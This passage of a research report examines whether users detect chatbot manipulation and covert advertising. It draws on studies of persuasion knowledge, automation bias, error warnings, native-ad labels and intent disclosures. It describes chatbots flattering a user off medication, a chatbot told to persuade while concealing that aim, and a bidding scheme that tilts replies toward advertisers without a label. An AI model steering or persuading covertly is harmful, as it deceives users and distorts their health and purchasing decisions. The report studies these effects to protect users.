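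Participants saw the replies in pairs, but a real user would see only one, so these figures are hard to apply to ordinary use. In one scenario, a user says they have stopped taking their medication, and the manipulative reply congratulates them on their spiritual journey. One participant found this "heart-warming" until they read the other reply, which advised seeing a doctor. Then they wondered, "what if what I'm doing is wrong?" and felt deceived.

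Participants had other advantages too. They were reading replies to somebody else's question, so they were more like observers with attention to spare than targets, and the interviewer kept asking about manipulation. They were also all under 30, and many studied computing or a related subject. These advantages probably raised recognition above its level in everyday use, yet 17 people still missed the flattery. The counts also leave out false alarms on the neutral replies.

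Recognizing a pattern didn't always make people dislike it. By the paper's wider count, 25 people recognized the flattery, and eight of them preferred the flattering reply. Only one of the 31 who recognized the product list preferred that reply. Another participant was immediately suspicious of the list because chatbots had given them "random Amazon links" before, but they also thought Amazon was a sensible place for a chatbot to send people. Participants were judging imaginary conversations, so their preferences don't show what anyone would buy.

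### Why people argue less with an AI

People can also defend an opinion by arguing for it, whether or not they have recognized a tactic. Tomaino and S. Jung studied this defense in experiments on matters of opinion, such as when to exercise, published in 2026 in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*. Participants who believed their partner was an AI used fewer negations and fewer words such as "but" and "however", and gave fewer reasons for their own position.

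When people defend a preference, the reasons they give also reinforce it in their own minds. Someone who replies that it is easier to get motivated in the morning, for example, is reminded why they prefer morning exercise. Tomaino proposes that people argue partly because they enjoy changing another person's mind. They don't expect that enjoyment from arguing with an AI, so they argue less and reinforce their own views less.

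Three variations of the experiment support the explanation. When the researchers told participants that the AI could be persuaded, participants argued more and the AI's advantage over a supposed human shrank. The same happened when the researchers gave participants the goal of persuading their partner. When participants received a one-way message they couldn't answer, the AI lost its advantage, as one would expect if the advantage came from participants arguing back less against an AI.

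Other studies have found less difference. Tech Policy Press' *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* reports little evidence that the AI's identity as a source explained its persuasiveness. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* describes research in which conversations with an AI reduced conspiracy beliefs whether or not people recognized it as an AI. The topics may explain part of the disagreement. A preference for morning exercise rests mostly on a person's own reasons, so whether they rehearse those reasons should matter more than it does for a claim about a conspiracy, which evidence can settle.

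Tomaino's participants could see that their partner disagreed with them, so the experiments provide little evidence about detection. They do suggest that people who notice that an AI disagrees with them may not resist it much. The effect probably matters less for product recommendations, because someone with no preference between two calorie apps has no position to defend.

### Whether users will learn

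Chatbot advertising is new, and people may get better at recognizing it. The persuasion knowledge model predicts that they will, since it holds that people build up persuasion knowledge through experience. *Notes on Friestad & Wright (1994)* uses telemarketing calls as an example. Motives also come to mind more easily when people have thought about them often and recently, and each sponsored item in ChatGPT reminds users that companies pay to appear there.

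The most direct evidence comes from interviews by Shi and colleagues, in which participants tended to notice a tactic more readily if they had met it before. Besides the person with the Amazon links, one participant recognized invented references because ChatGPT had given them fake ones before. Another was wary of personal questions after a chatbot had asked about their boss during a conversation about careers. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because it rests on what people said in interviews, and people who notice manipulation more easily would also have more past cases to remember.

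In each of these examples, the user could also see that something was wrong. Someone who follows a reference and lands on the wrong article can see the mistake. Someone who pays twelve dollars a month for a decent calorie app may never find out about the free one, let alone that the chatbot's owner was paid. Adults have had a lifetime of practice with other people's lies, yet in experiments they correctly tell lies from truths only about 54% of the time, perhaps partly because they seldom find out which statements were false.

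General experience with chatbots doesn't seem to be enough for people to notice promotion. Most people in the e-book experiment were regular chatbot users and still missed it. But they gained most of that experience before ChatGPT carried advertising, so the result can't show what they would learn from a few years of chatbot advertising.

Labeled advertisements might make users less alert to unlabeled promotion. A user who sees a marked box under every answer may conclude that promotion always appears in such a box, and so trust the answer above it more. OpenAI encourages this conclusion by promising that ads won't influence its chatbot's answers, and the conclusion is correct as long as the company keeps that promise. But it would mislead the user on another company's chatbot that mixes promotion into its answers.

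If users do become more suspicious, they may also suspect replies that aren't steering them. The customers at the sunglasses kiosk had years of experience with salespeople, and they distrusted compliments that had no sales motive. Chatbot users could likewise report more steering without getting better at telling steered replies from neutral ones. To find out, researchers would have to test people with both kinds of reply at intervals over months or years, which none of the experiments described so far did.

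## How trust and over-reliance reduce checking

People also check a machine less when it usually works. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when its automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Lee and See describe the accident in *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of why people rely on machines too much or too little. The crew presumably knew that equipment can fail, much as most chatbot users know that chatbots make mistakes.

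Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's advice without checking it enough. It leads to errors of commission, where people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, where they miss something because the system didn't mention it. In the calorie example, a user makes an error of commission by installing the twelve-dollar app because the chatbot recommended it, and an error of omission by not looking for a free app when the reply doesn't mention one.

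Users can look up the price of an app that the chatbot names, but omissions are harder to catch because nothing in the answer points to the missing app.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed automation bias together with complacency, which is poor monitoring of a system that seems to be working. They found that complacency occurs when people do several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. Campbell and Kirmani's busy customers were slow to suspect a salesperson for a similar reason. Letting attention drift in this way can be reasonable, since people use these systems partly to free their attention for other things, and verifying every line of a diet plan could take as much effort as writing it.

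Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated systems, is the only psychological bias that the European Union's AI Act names, according to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025). Article 14 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to enable human overseers to "remain aware" of it. Laux and Ruschemeier expect this to be hard to enforce, partly because nobody can prove that an overseer relied too much on the system when the right decision is unknown. The rule is meant for overseers in fields such as asylum and education, so it does little for someone choosing a calorie app.

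### Matching trust to the system

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help someone achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and could hurt them. Reliance is behavior, such as following the agent's advice. Trust and reliance do not always match. For example, a user may distrust a chatbot but follow its advice because they have no time to look elsewhere.

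Trust calibration is how closely a person's reliance on a system matches the reliance it deserves. Lee and See call it overtrust when trust exceeds what the system can do and distrust when trust falls short. They aim for appropriate reliance, which here means accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice.

Suppose a chatbot makes 100 recommendations, 90 good and 10 bad (these numbers are invented). A user who accepts all of them makes 90 right decisions. A more careful user rejects six of the bad recommendations but also nine of the good ones, and makes 87 right decisions. The careful user accepts only 40% of the bad advice, yet is right less often overall.

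Whether the extra care is worthwhile depends on how much each kind of mistake costs. If following a bad recommendation costs $50 and passing up a good one costs $5, the user who accepts everything loses $500. The careful user loses $200 by following four bad recommendations and $45 by passing up nine good ones, for a total of $245. If both kinds of mistake cost the same, accepting everything would be the better policy.

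Trusting people are not necessarily worse at noticing when automation fails. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4% of its failures, while people who scored low detected 18.7%. They suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to how well a system performs. If so, telling users to trust chatbots less could fail to help, because users need to adjust their trust when a chatbot's advice gets worse.

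Trust can also be well calibrated on average but wrong about a particular answer. Lee and See use the term "functional specificity" for trust that distinguishes between the parts of a system. A user with this kind of trust might accept the chatbot's daily calorie target but check the app it recommends. They use "temporal specificity" for trust that follows changes in the system over time. Someone who learned to trust a chatbot before it carried advertising would need temporal specificity to notice that the reasons for trust had changed.

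### Influence that people don't feel

People may fail to correct for a biased system because they don't realize how much it has affected them. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) tested this with 120 people who watched moving dots for one second and estimated what percentage had moved from left to right. Each person worked with three algorithms in turn. One was always correct, one gave estimates about 25 points too high on average, and one made errors of the same average size in both directions.

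On each trial, participants gave their own estimate before they saw the algorithm's, so they couldn't copy it. Their estimates still drifted towards the biased algorithm's, from 0.6 points too high when they worked alone to 2.7 points too high when they worked with it. In a follow-up, 50 people worked for longer with only the biased algorithm, and their bias rose by 5 points and was still growing. The algorithm with random errors had no such effect, presumably because its errors didn't form a pattern that anyone could learn.

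Participants said afterwards that the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one. But when Glickman and Sharot put the two effects on a common scale, the biased algorithm had made participants' estimates more biased by about as much as the accurate one had made them more accurate. Participants also reported no more influence from the biased algorithm than from the one with random errors. They may have judged influence by how much they valued the advice, which would explain why they thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more. This is another reason to measure influence through people's choices instead of asking them about it.

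The shift in the main experiment was only about two points on a 100-point scale. But the biased algorithm was off by a quarter of the scale, and participants could see each display for themselves. A user who asks about an unfamiliar product has much less evidence for judging the answer.

Labeling an answer as AI also made people more likely to accept it. In another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments, people judged whether a set of faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw a second opinion and could change their answer. When the second opinion disagreed with theirs, they switched 33% of the time if it came from an AI and 11% if it came from a person. When the researchers swapped the labels, people switched 32% of the time for human answers labeled as AI and 17% for AI answers labeled as human. So most of the immediate deference came from what people believed about the source. Tomaino's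 participants showed similar deference on matters of opinion, arguing back less when they thought they were dealing with an AI.

### Telling people that the AI makes mistakes

An obvious remedy is to tell users that the system can be wrong. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tried this in three experiments with a fictitious disease. Participants classified tissue samples as positive or negative, depending on whether dark or light cells were more common. The task was easy. An AI recommended an answer for each of 60 samples. It was right on 50 and wrong on the other ten, which all had the same 60/40 split of dark and light cells. Participants then classified 25 more samples without the AI.

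In the first experiment, with 175 students, one group learned that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, and another learned that 80% were correct. A third group received neither figure. In the other two experiments, with 198 and 243 people, some participants read a general warning that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased. The third experiment also had a group that read the warning but never had the AI's help.

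The table shows how often people answered wrongly on the kind of sample that the AI got wrong. There were only two possible answers, so while the AI was on, a wrong answer meant agreeing with it. The figures for the second experiment are averages of two equal-sized subgroups.

| Experiment and group | Wrong with the AI on | Wrong after it was switched off |
|---|---|---|
| 1: told "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
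| 1: told "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1: told neither | 29% | 19% |
| 2: warned | 17% | 13.5% |
| 2: not warned | 29.5% | 27.5% |
| 3: warned | 32% | 15% |
| 3: not warned | 35% | 24% |
| 3: warned, never had the AI | 4% | 6% |

Vicente and Matute conclude that stating the risk of error helps, and that it helps more than stating the accuracy. The second experiment supports the first claim well, since the warning roughly halved errors both with the AI and afterwards. The evidence for the second claim is thin. Students who read "20% wrong" made fewer errors than those who read "80% correct", but the difference was not statistically significant. They did significantly better only than students given no figure, and only in the second half of the trials with the AI.

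The third experiment repeated the second with a similar number of people in each AI group, and the warning made almost no difference while the AI was on. Vicente and Matute emphasize that afterwards the unwarned group made significantly more errors than people who had never used the AI, while the warned group did not. However, the warned and unwarned groups didn't differ significantly from each other, so this is weak evidence that the warning protected anyone. Together, the experiments suggest that a warning about errors can reduce over-reliance, but not dependably. Vicente and Matute also cite earlier work in which people followed incorrect advice even after researchers told them it was not always correct.

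People can evidently know roughly how often a system fails without knowing which answers to reject. In the third experiment, more than 80% of the people who had the AI said they had detected errors in its recommendations. On average they estimated its error rate at about 20%, close to the true figure of 16.7%. Yet they had accepted about a third of its wrong recommendations, on a task that people without the AI got right 96% of the time. In the first experiment, the students who had no figure estimated the error rate most accurately but made the most errors.

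Some people may have noticed the errors only in retrospect, when the researchers asked about them. Others may have noticed but assumed the AI could see something they couldn't. In all three experiments, the people who followed the bad advice most tended to rate the AI as more helpful.

### Why steering is harder to check than a mistake

These experiments are about errors, and nearly every sample or display had a right answer, so a participant who doubted the AI could count the cells. But a user who buys a decent calorie app on a chatbot's recommendation may never find out that anything was wrong with the recommendation, and each satisfying purchase gives the user another reason to trust the chatbot.

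Vicente and Matute kept the AI's errors out of the first ten trials because an early failure might have made people less willing to rely on it. A chatbot's owner would benefit in the same way from adding paid recommendations only after people had come to rely on the chatbot, whether or not the owner planned it.

Accurate answers can mislead users about a chatbot's motives, and Lee and See's account of trust explains why. They identify three bases of trust: performance (what the system does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). With people, purpose includes whether someone has a motive to lie. People also reason from one basis to another, so good performance can lead them to infer good intentions. When a chatbot gives a correct calorie target, a user may go from trusting its arithmetic to trusting its recommendations, even though the correct target is no evidence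 of who pays for them. Improving the arithmetic further would then make the steering more effective.

Vicente and Matute's experiments came closer to steering with a few samples that participants saw after the AI was switched off. These had equal numbers of dark and light cells, so there was no right answer, like a choice between two equally good apps. In the third experiment, people who had used the AI were more likely than the others to classify these samples in the direction of its bias. In the first two, neither the error rate nor the general warning significantly reduced this tendency. The samples were few and the measure was crude, so this is only weak evidence that a warning about mistakes helps least when no answer is clearly wrong.

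Some evidence from experiments with language models suggests that over-reliance carries over to chatbots. In the headline-checking study by He and colleagues, people's trust followed the chatbots' verdicts even when those verdicts were wrong and most people had recognized the chatbots' slant. Chatbots also usually give reasons, and reasons don't always make people more critical. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) discusses evidence that people treat an explanation as a general sign of competence instead of examining its content. In the calorie example, "the easiest way to stay consistent" may reassure the user simply because it is a reason.

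In other respects, the older research could overstate the problem. Its participants had at most a small bonus at stake and could not consult another source, while a shopper can open a second website. Many people also distrust companies more than machines. If they see a chatbot as a company's salesperson, their doubts about its purpose might offset their confidence in its performance.

### Making people think first

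Doctors have tried to prevent hasty diagnoses with checklists and "time-outs" that interrupt them as they decide. Psychologists call such measures cognitive forcing functions. Buçinca and colleagues applied the idea to AI advice because they believed that people rarely examine each recommendation and instead form a general impression of how good the AI is.

Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals. For each meal, they had to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it with something similar in flavor but lower in carbohydrates. A simulated AI made suggestions with explanations, but a quarter of the time it overlooked the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing the wrong ingredient. Some participants saw its suggestion immediately, in some cases with a note when the AI was unsure. Others used one of three forcing designs, which required them to choose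 an answer before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to ask for it.

The three designs did about equally well, so the table combines them. It covers only the choice of which ingredient to remove.

| Result | No AI | AI advice shown at once | AI advice with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Chose correctly when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
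| Chose correctly across all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance by a quarter and more than tripled the share of people who got the answer right despite bad advice. Even with forcing, people given bad advice did much worse on these questions than people who had no AI. For the full decision, which also included picking the best replacement, the drop in over-reliance from 30% to 26% was not significant.

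Forcing also didn't make people more accurate overall. The averages imply that accuracy fell from about 72% to about 67% on questions where the AI was right, which offset most of the gain on questions where it was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues didn't report a test of this difference, and it could be due to chance. But it matches the invented example, in which the careful user rejects more bad advice and also some good advice.

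Participants rated the forcing designs as slightly more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64) but found the task no more difficult. They also trusted the system slightly less and were slightly less inclined to use it, though neither difference was significant. Across designs, people tended to do better against wrong advice with the systems they trusted and liked less. Companies therefore have little reason to make customers more critical of a chatbot, since doing so would make it a little less pleasant to use, and a company that profits from steering has even less reason. A 30-second wait per question would also add six minutes to a session of a dozen questions.

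The benefit also varied by person and task. When the advice was bad, forcing significantly improved the full decision only among people who enjoy effortful thinking (from 2% to 11% correct). For the simpler choice of which ingredient to remove, it helped other people almost as much.

Deciding first is the easiest of these measures for users to adopt on their own, but two of the experiments above give reasons for caution. Glickman and Sharot's participants always answered before seeing the algorithm's answer, but their answers still became biased because they had learned from earlier rounds. People in the budget task run by Fisher and colleagues also decided first, and the slanted chatbots still swayed them, though the study can't show whether they would have been swayed more if they hadn't decided first.

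People who ask a chatbot for a calorie app often have no candidate in mind, so it is harder for them to make their own guess first than it is for someone judging which ingredient in a meal has the most carbohydrates. They could instead write down what they need and the most they would pay before they ask. With a limit of five dollars a month, they would reject the twelve-dollar app even if they suspected nothing. A limit wouldn't help if the chatbot steered them toward one of two apps at the same price.

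Users are unlikely to discover an option the chatbot left out just by thinking harder about the one it recommended. Asking for a comparison table can reveal the missing option, as it did in the flight-booking tests by Maier and colleagues, but real users would have to remember to ask and then read the table before accepting the recommendation beneath it.

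## What research on disguised advertising in news and search found

News sites and search engines were selling advertising that looks like their ordinary content years before chatbots did, and many countries require them to label it. Researchers have therefore been able to test whether labels help unsuspecting people recognize the advertising, and have found that they help only a little. Amazeen notes in *Native Advertising in a Mobile Era* (2021) that fewer than a quarter of readers generally recognize a paid news article as advertising.

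### Labels that readers overlook or misunderstand

A bank that wants more customers to use its app could buy a banner ad, which many readers would ignore, or pay a newspaper's website to run an article about how attached Americans have become to banking by phone. The article uses the site's own typeface and layout, reads like any other feature, and mentions the bank only a couple of times. Amazeen and Wojdynski point out in *The effects of disclosure format on native advertising recognition and audience perceptions* (2018) that often only the label identifies such an article as an ad.

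Many labels are vague, such as "partner content", "in association with" or "brought to you by". Even when the label is "sponsored", many readers don't realize that somebody paid for the article. Publishers also have a reason to make labels hard to notice, because advertisers are paying for the resemblance to journalism. Amazeen and Wojdynski cite evidence that some publishers made their labels less prominent after advertisers worried that readers would recognize the advertising too easily.

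The University of Georgia's *Despite growth, native advertising is still difficult for consumers to recognize* describes two experiments in which Bartosz Wojdynski and Nathaniel Evans compared labels. In the first, 242 people read two online stories, an editorial one and a native advertisement that quoted an executive of a fictitious company. The advertisement came in twelve versions, which combined four label wordings ("advertising", "sponsored by", "brand voice" and "presented by") with three positions (the top, middle or bottom of the page).

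Only 17 of the 242 readers (7%) identified the second story as advertising. Readers were seven times more likely to do so when the label used "advertising" or "sponsored" than when it used a vaguer phrase, but that ratio comes from very few people. If equal numbers of readers saw clear and vague labels, about 15 recognized the advertisement with a clear label and two with a vague one. Roughly seven in eight readers who saw a clear label would then still have failed to recognize the advertisement.

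In their second experiment, Wojdynski and Evans tracked readers' eye movements. They found that 40% of readers looked at the label when it was at the top of the page, 90% when it was in the middle and 60% when it was at the bottom. The US Federal Trade Commission had recommended the top position for print. Readers probably go straight to the headline and skip the space above it, where websites often put banners. The differences in visual attention statistically accounted for the effect of the label's position on whether readers recognized the article as advertising.

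But readers who looked at the label often still didn't recognize the article as advertising. Only 17% of readers in the eye-tracking experiment did. If the three label positions had equal numbers of readers, about 63% looked at the label, so at most about a quarter of those who looked recognized the article as advertising. Some may have glanced at the label without reading it. Still, if that ratio held for a label that everyone looked at, three in four readers would take the article for journalism.

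### Which labels work better, and for whom

Amazeen and Wojdynski ran a larger test in early 2017 with a representative sample of 800 American adults. Most saw a real Bank of America advertisement, a 515-word article about mobile banking, on a page from the *New York Times*, the *Wall Street Journal* or the online publisher Vox. The researchers varied the label's wording and prominence, and whether the bank's logo appeared beside it.

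| What varied | Version of the label | Readers who recognized the advertisement |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "Partner content" | 3.4% |
| Wording | "Sponsored content" | 9.8% |
| Wording | "Paid advertisement from" the bank | 12.0% |
| Prominence | Light gray text on white | 5.5% |
| Prominence | Larger text on a red box | 11.0% |
| Logo | Absent | 6.6% |
| Logo | Present | 10.5% |

The disclosure's wording and prominence both had statistically significant effects on recognition, while the evidence for the logo was weaker. The difference between "sponsored content" and "paid advertisement" could be due to chance, so the main lesson about wording is to avoid terms like "partner". Overall, 9% of people who saw the native advertisement recognized it as advertising. A red box and plain language roughly double or triple a very low recognition rate, which is a worthwhile improvement, but most readers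 still don't recognize the advertisement.

To measure recognition, Amazeen and Wojdynski first asked participants whether there had been any advertising on the page, and 48% said yes. They then asked these people where it was and how they knew, and counted only answers that pointed to the article or the whole page. If they had counted everyone who said yes to the first question, detection would have seemed about five times as common. But the strict count may have missed some readers who knew that the bank had paid for the article but thought "advertising" meant banners.

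Each extra year of education raised a reader's odds of recognizing the advertisement by about a third, and each extra decade of age lowered them by about a quarter. In a second paper on the same readers, Amazeen and Wojdynski report that those who follow the news for information were also more likely to recognize it. Knowing how news organizations work seems to help too, according to *Conferring Resistance to Digital Disinformation*.

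Ofcom, the British communications regulator, found that older people were better than young people at spotting paid search results. Among people who use search engines, 59% of those over 65 could identify sponsored links, compared with 37% of those aged 16 to 24 (*Adults’ Media Use and Attitudes Report*, 2025). Teenagers did well with a different format. The news site DIGIT reports that when Ofcom showed 13- to 17-year-olds an Instagram post of an actress holding a Samsung phone, 68% were confident that they could recognize online advertising and also identified the post as influencer marketing.

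One explanation is that people get better at recognizing the kinds of advertising they have seen most often. That would fit the persuasion knowledge model and mean that nobody has much of an advantage in recognizing advertising from chatbots. Another is that older people are warier of search results in general, in which case they might also mistake more unpaid results for ads.

### Paid results in search

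Only 51% of search engine users in Ofcom's 2025 report could identify the sponsored links, although search advertising should be much easier to spot than native advertising in news. Each search advertisement is a separate item with its own label, and unpaid results appear on the same page for comparison.

The next year's figure was almost the same, at 52% correctly identifying paid search results, although 81% said they could recognize advertising (Price, 2026, *Media audiences are engaged, but selective and skeptical*). The survey covered 7,533 adults in late 2025, according to Ofcom's *Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles* (2026). Ofcom had changed its methods, so the one-point increase means little. The gap between confidence and performance is more informative, and it is another reason to distrust studies that ask people whether they would notice steering.

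Search engines have made advertisements harder to recognize over time. Zelch, Hagen and Potthast (2023), in *Commercialized Generative AI*, describe how advertisements used to appear in a separate column to the right of the results. Search engines moved them above the results once studies showed that users concentrate on the top of the page, and many advertisements now copy the layout and colors of unpaid results. Advertisers pay only when somebody clicks, so a search company earns more if users don't avoid the advertisements.

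Zelch and colleagues also cite a study in which fewer than 2% of German searchers could reliably distinguish advertisements from unpaid results. This is far below Ofcom's 51%, probably because the tasks were different. Recognizing that the links at the top of one page are sponsored is easier than sorting paid and unpaid results without mistakes. Neither figure measures how many people notice advertising during an ordinary search, when nobody is asking them about it.

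Better labels seem to help in search. In a 2017 study, Federal Trade Commission (FTC) staff showed one group of people existing advertisements and another group the same advertisements with clearer labels, and tracked their eye movements. The study used four search advertisements and four native ones, half on computers and half on phones. According to National Law Review's *Reading Between Blurred Lines*, the changes included replacing "Sponsored" with "Ad", altering colors and fonts, and changing the background shading.

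The FTC concluded that such "commonsense" changes can greatly increase the likelihood that people recognize advertising. The news experiments found an effect in the same direction. The size of the FTC's effect is uncertain because only 24 people saw the original advertisements, according to MediaPost's article *FTC*, so each person counts for about four percentage points. The staff also changed several things about the labels, so it is hard to tell how much a new word or a darker background would help alone.

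### From seeing a label to responding to it

Most theories of persuasion start with a person who knows that a message is meant to persuade them. The covert advertising recognition and effects (CARE) model, which Wojdynski and Evans proposed in 2020, starts earlier, with how someone decides what kind of message they are reading. Amazeen's account of the model shows several points at which the reader of the bank's article could fail to recognize it as advertising.

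A label can work only if the reader is able and motivated to process the page. Ability depends partly on the situation, since people have less attention to spare when they are reading on a small screen or a noisy train. Motivation depends on how much the reader cares about the article, and someone reading to pass the time has little reason to wonder who wrote it.

The reader can then recognize the advertising by two routes. In the "top-down" route, they see the label, understand that it means payment, and apply it to the article. In the "bottom-up" route, they work it out from the message or its surroundings, perhaps because the same bank keeps coming up or the tone is too enthusiastic. Both routes lead to what the model calls an advertising schema, the reader's stored idea of what advertisements are like, and the reader now sees the article about phone banking as an attempt to sell it.

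Readers who recognize an article as advertising may argue with it, think less of the newspaper, or decide that the information is useful anyway. In the model, their response depends partly on how they judge the information and the way the advertisement was presented, including whether the publisher seemed open about the payment.

Amazeen tested the first part of the model by randomly assigning 82 students to read an article on a phone or a desktop computer. On phones, 5% (about two people) recognized the advertising, compared with 23% (about ten people) on computers. The result is plausible but preliminary. When Amazeen controlled for news habits, views of the newspaper and the choice of sponsor, the effect of the device remained significant but the statistical model as a whole did not.

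Amazeen also varied motivation. Some students read the article only for as long as it interested them, while others had to read it carefully and expect questions about its format, author and source. Recognition was 8% in the first group and 28% in the second. But the first group included everyone whose article had no label, and none of those students recognized any advertising. Judging by the totals in the paper, about 15% of the casual readers whose article had a label recognized the advertising. The instruction to read carefully was also a strong hint to look at the source, yet nearly three-quarters of the students who received it missed the advertising.

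The students without a label, and a similar group in Amazeen's online pilot study of 565 participants, read the same articles with a reporter's name in place of the sponsor's. In the pilot, 20% of people with a label called the article advertising, compared with 2% of people without one. Treating the 2% as false alarms gives a d′ of about 1.2 and a criterion of about 1.4, which means the label gave readers useful evidence but they were very reluctant to call anything in a newspaper an advertisement.

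Strictly speaking, the 2% were right, because both articles had started out as advertisements, one for Bank of America and one for the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. Amazeen had changed the byline but kept the promotional text. Almost nobody recognized the advertising from the text alone, though these articles mentioned the company only twice. A more heavily promotional article would have given readers more clues, as the dinner-party answer with about ten brands did in the search experiment by Zelch and colleagues.

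### Whether recognition changes the reader's mind

People who recognize a native advertisement tend to like it less. In the Bank of America experiment, those who recognized the advertising mentally argued against the article more and rated the publisher's credibility at 3.93 out of 7, compared with 4.46 among readers who missed it. Recognition may have triggered this negative reaction, as Amazeen and Wojdynski conclude, but the people who recognized the advertisement were also younger, better educated and perhaps more critical to begin with. They also viewed journalism in general more favorably, which the researchers hadn't expected.

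Even if recognition caused the whole difference, a drop of about half a point among the 9% of readers who recognized the advertising would lower the average rating by only about 0.05 points. A publisher would hardly notice that, and so has little incentive to make its labels clearer. If a clearer label led half of all readers to recognize the advertising, the average rating would fall by more than five times as much.

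A clear label can also reassure people. *Consumer Responses to Covert Marketing Communications* (2022), an experiment with 600 American adults, compared the labels "advertisement" and "brand voice". The clearer label, "advertisement", made the sponsorship seem more transparent, which improved people's evaluations of the advertising. Amazeen and Wojdynski likewise found readers most receptive when publishers seemed open about the payment. So a label can improve detection without reducing influence by the same amount, because openness leads some readers to trust the message more.

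### What carries over to chatbots

The findings about labels should apply fairly directly when a chatbot shows an advertisement as a separate item. A label is likely to work better where the user is already reading than in a corner or above the text. In the experiment by Tang and colleagues, about half of the people shown a small "Sponsored" link in the corner of the reply noticed it, a rate between those for labels at the top and bottom of a news page. "Advertisement" or "sponsored" should also work better than "partner", and companies should test their labels on phones as well as large screens.

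Even then, the label has to change how the user reads the recommendation. Most shoppers in the chatbot bookshop reported no bias, although the "Sponsored" labels were visible. Similarly, in the eye-tracking study, many more people looked at the label than recognized the advertising.

Advertising inside the answer is harder to deal with. In a small pilot study in 2023, Zelch and colleagues asked chatbots to work brands into existing texts, and three people rated how unobtrusive the results were. The chatbots did badly when the topic had nothing to do with the brand. In one account of the 2018 Turkish elections, GPT-4 added that many people had "relied on Samsung devices to stay informed". The chatbots did much better with recipes, where one listed Nescafé among the ingredients of a cake. A brand that looks out of place gives users a bottom-up cue, but advertisers would rather appear in relevant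 answers, where their brands fit in more easily.

A company could still label the Nescafé, because it is a particular item in a particular line. Whether a label is possible depends on how the advertising enters the reply. *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles* (Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of proposal for selling advertising in chatbot replies. In one, advertisers bid for a place in the text, such as a paragraph, and the advertisement remains a unit somewhat separate from the rest. In the other, they bid to change the probabilities with which the model chooses each word, so the entire reply may lean in their favor.

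An invented example shows why a label doesn't work for the second kind. Suppose that when the calorie reply is about to name an app, the ordinary model would name the free one 60% of the time and the twelve-dollar one 20% of the time, while the advertiser's model would always name the twelve-dollar one. If the chatbot averages the two models' probabilities and gives the advertiser's a weight of one quarter, the chance of the twelve-dollar app doubles to 40% (three-quarters of 20% plus one quarter of 100%), and the chance of the free app falls to 45%.

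The payment changed the odds that the reply would name the twelve-dollar app, but nobody inserted an advertisement into it. In some of the replies that name the app, the ordinary model would have named it too. The same averaging happens at every other word, including those that describe the competing apps. Heineking and colleagues describe a proposal to limit how far the reply can drift from what the ordinary model would have written. That would reduce the influence, but there would still be no separate advertisement to label.

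Steering can go unlabeled even without such an auction. In the bookshop, the "Sponsored" label appeared on the book the chatbot was promoting, but nothing marked the caveats it attached to that book's rivals. If the calorie reply never mentions the free app, there is no sentence to label. A political slant can likewise consist of arguments that a chatbot leaves out.

News readers who understand a label can also respond to it more easily. They can discount or skip the bank's article and still use the rest of the newspaper. Someone who asked for a calorie plan still needs the plan. A notice on the whole reply could disclose that an advertiser influenced it, but the user would have to work out whether to doubt the daily target, the advice about weighing food, or only the app.

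## Labels and statements of intent in chatbot conversations

A notice in a chatbot conversation can state that the user is talking to an AI (an identity disclosure), that someone paid to promote an item (a sponsorship label), or what the operator has told the AI to achieve (an intent disclosure). In the calorie plan example, these might read "You are chatting with an AI", "Sponsored" next to the app's name, and "We have told this assistant to recommend this app". Only the intent disclosure gives the user a reason to reread the whole reply and ask why it never mentions a free app.

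### What an intent disclosure adds to an AI label

In late July 2026, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr compared an identity disclosure with an intent disclosure in an experiment with 1,500 UK adults. Participants rated their support for one of 60 policies from 0 to 100, exchanged two to six rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for it, and rated the policy again. Everyone talked to the same chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6-terra and was instructed to persuade people with facts and evidence and not to tell them that persuasion was its goal.

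About a third of the participants saw no notice. Another third saw a card with the EU's official "AI generated" badge, which explained that they were about to talk to a chatbot. A banner repeated this above and below the chat. The rest saw the same card with an intent disclosure added. The disclosure stated that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion, named the position it would argue for, described its methods, and quoted the instructions themselves. It also stated that the chatbot had instructions not to mention that it was trying to persuade them. The server that ran the chatbot received no information about which notice each participant had seen, so the chatbot couldn't adjust its arguments accordingly.

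| | No notice | AI label | AI label and intent disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average shift towards the chatbot's position (out of 100) | 12.6 | 13.1 | 6.3 |
| Correctly recalled the AI label or intent disclosure | – | 97.8% | 79.1% |
| Persuasion knowledge compared with no notice (7-point scale) | – | −0.14 | +0.57 |
| Openly disagreed with the chatbot during the chat | 7.1% | 7.5% | 15.5% |

The AI label made no measurable difference to people's attitudes. After adjustment for initial attitudes, the shifts with and without the label differed by less than a tenth of a point, and the data rule out an effect of more than about two points either way. People probably learned nothing new from the label, since 98% of those who saw no notice said afterwards that they had been talking to an AI chatbot. A label could matter more where readers don't know that AI is involved, as on the Reddit forum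 where researchers posted AI-written comments, but the experiment didn't test this.

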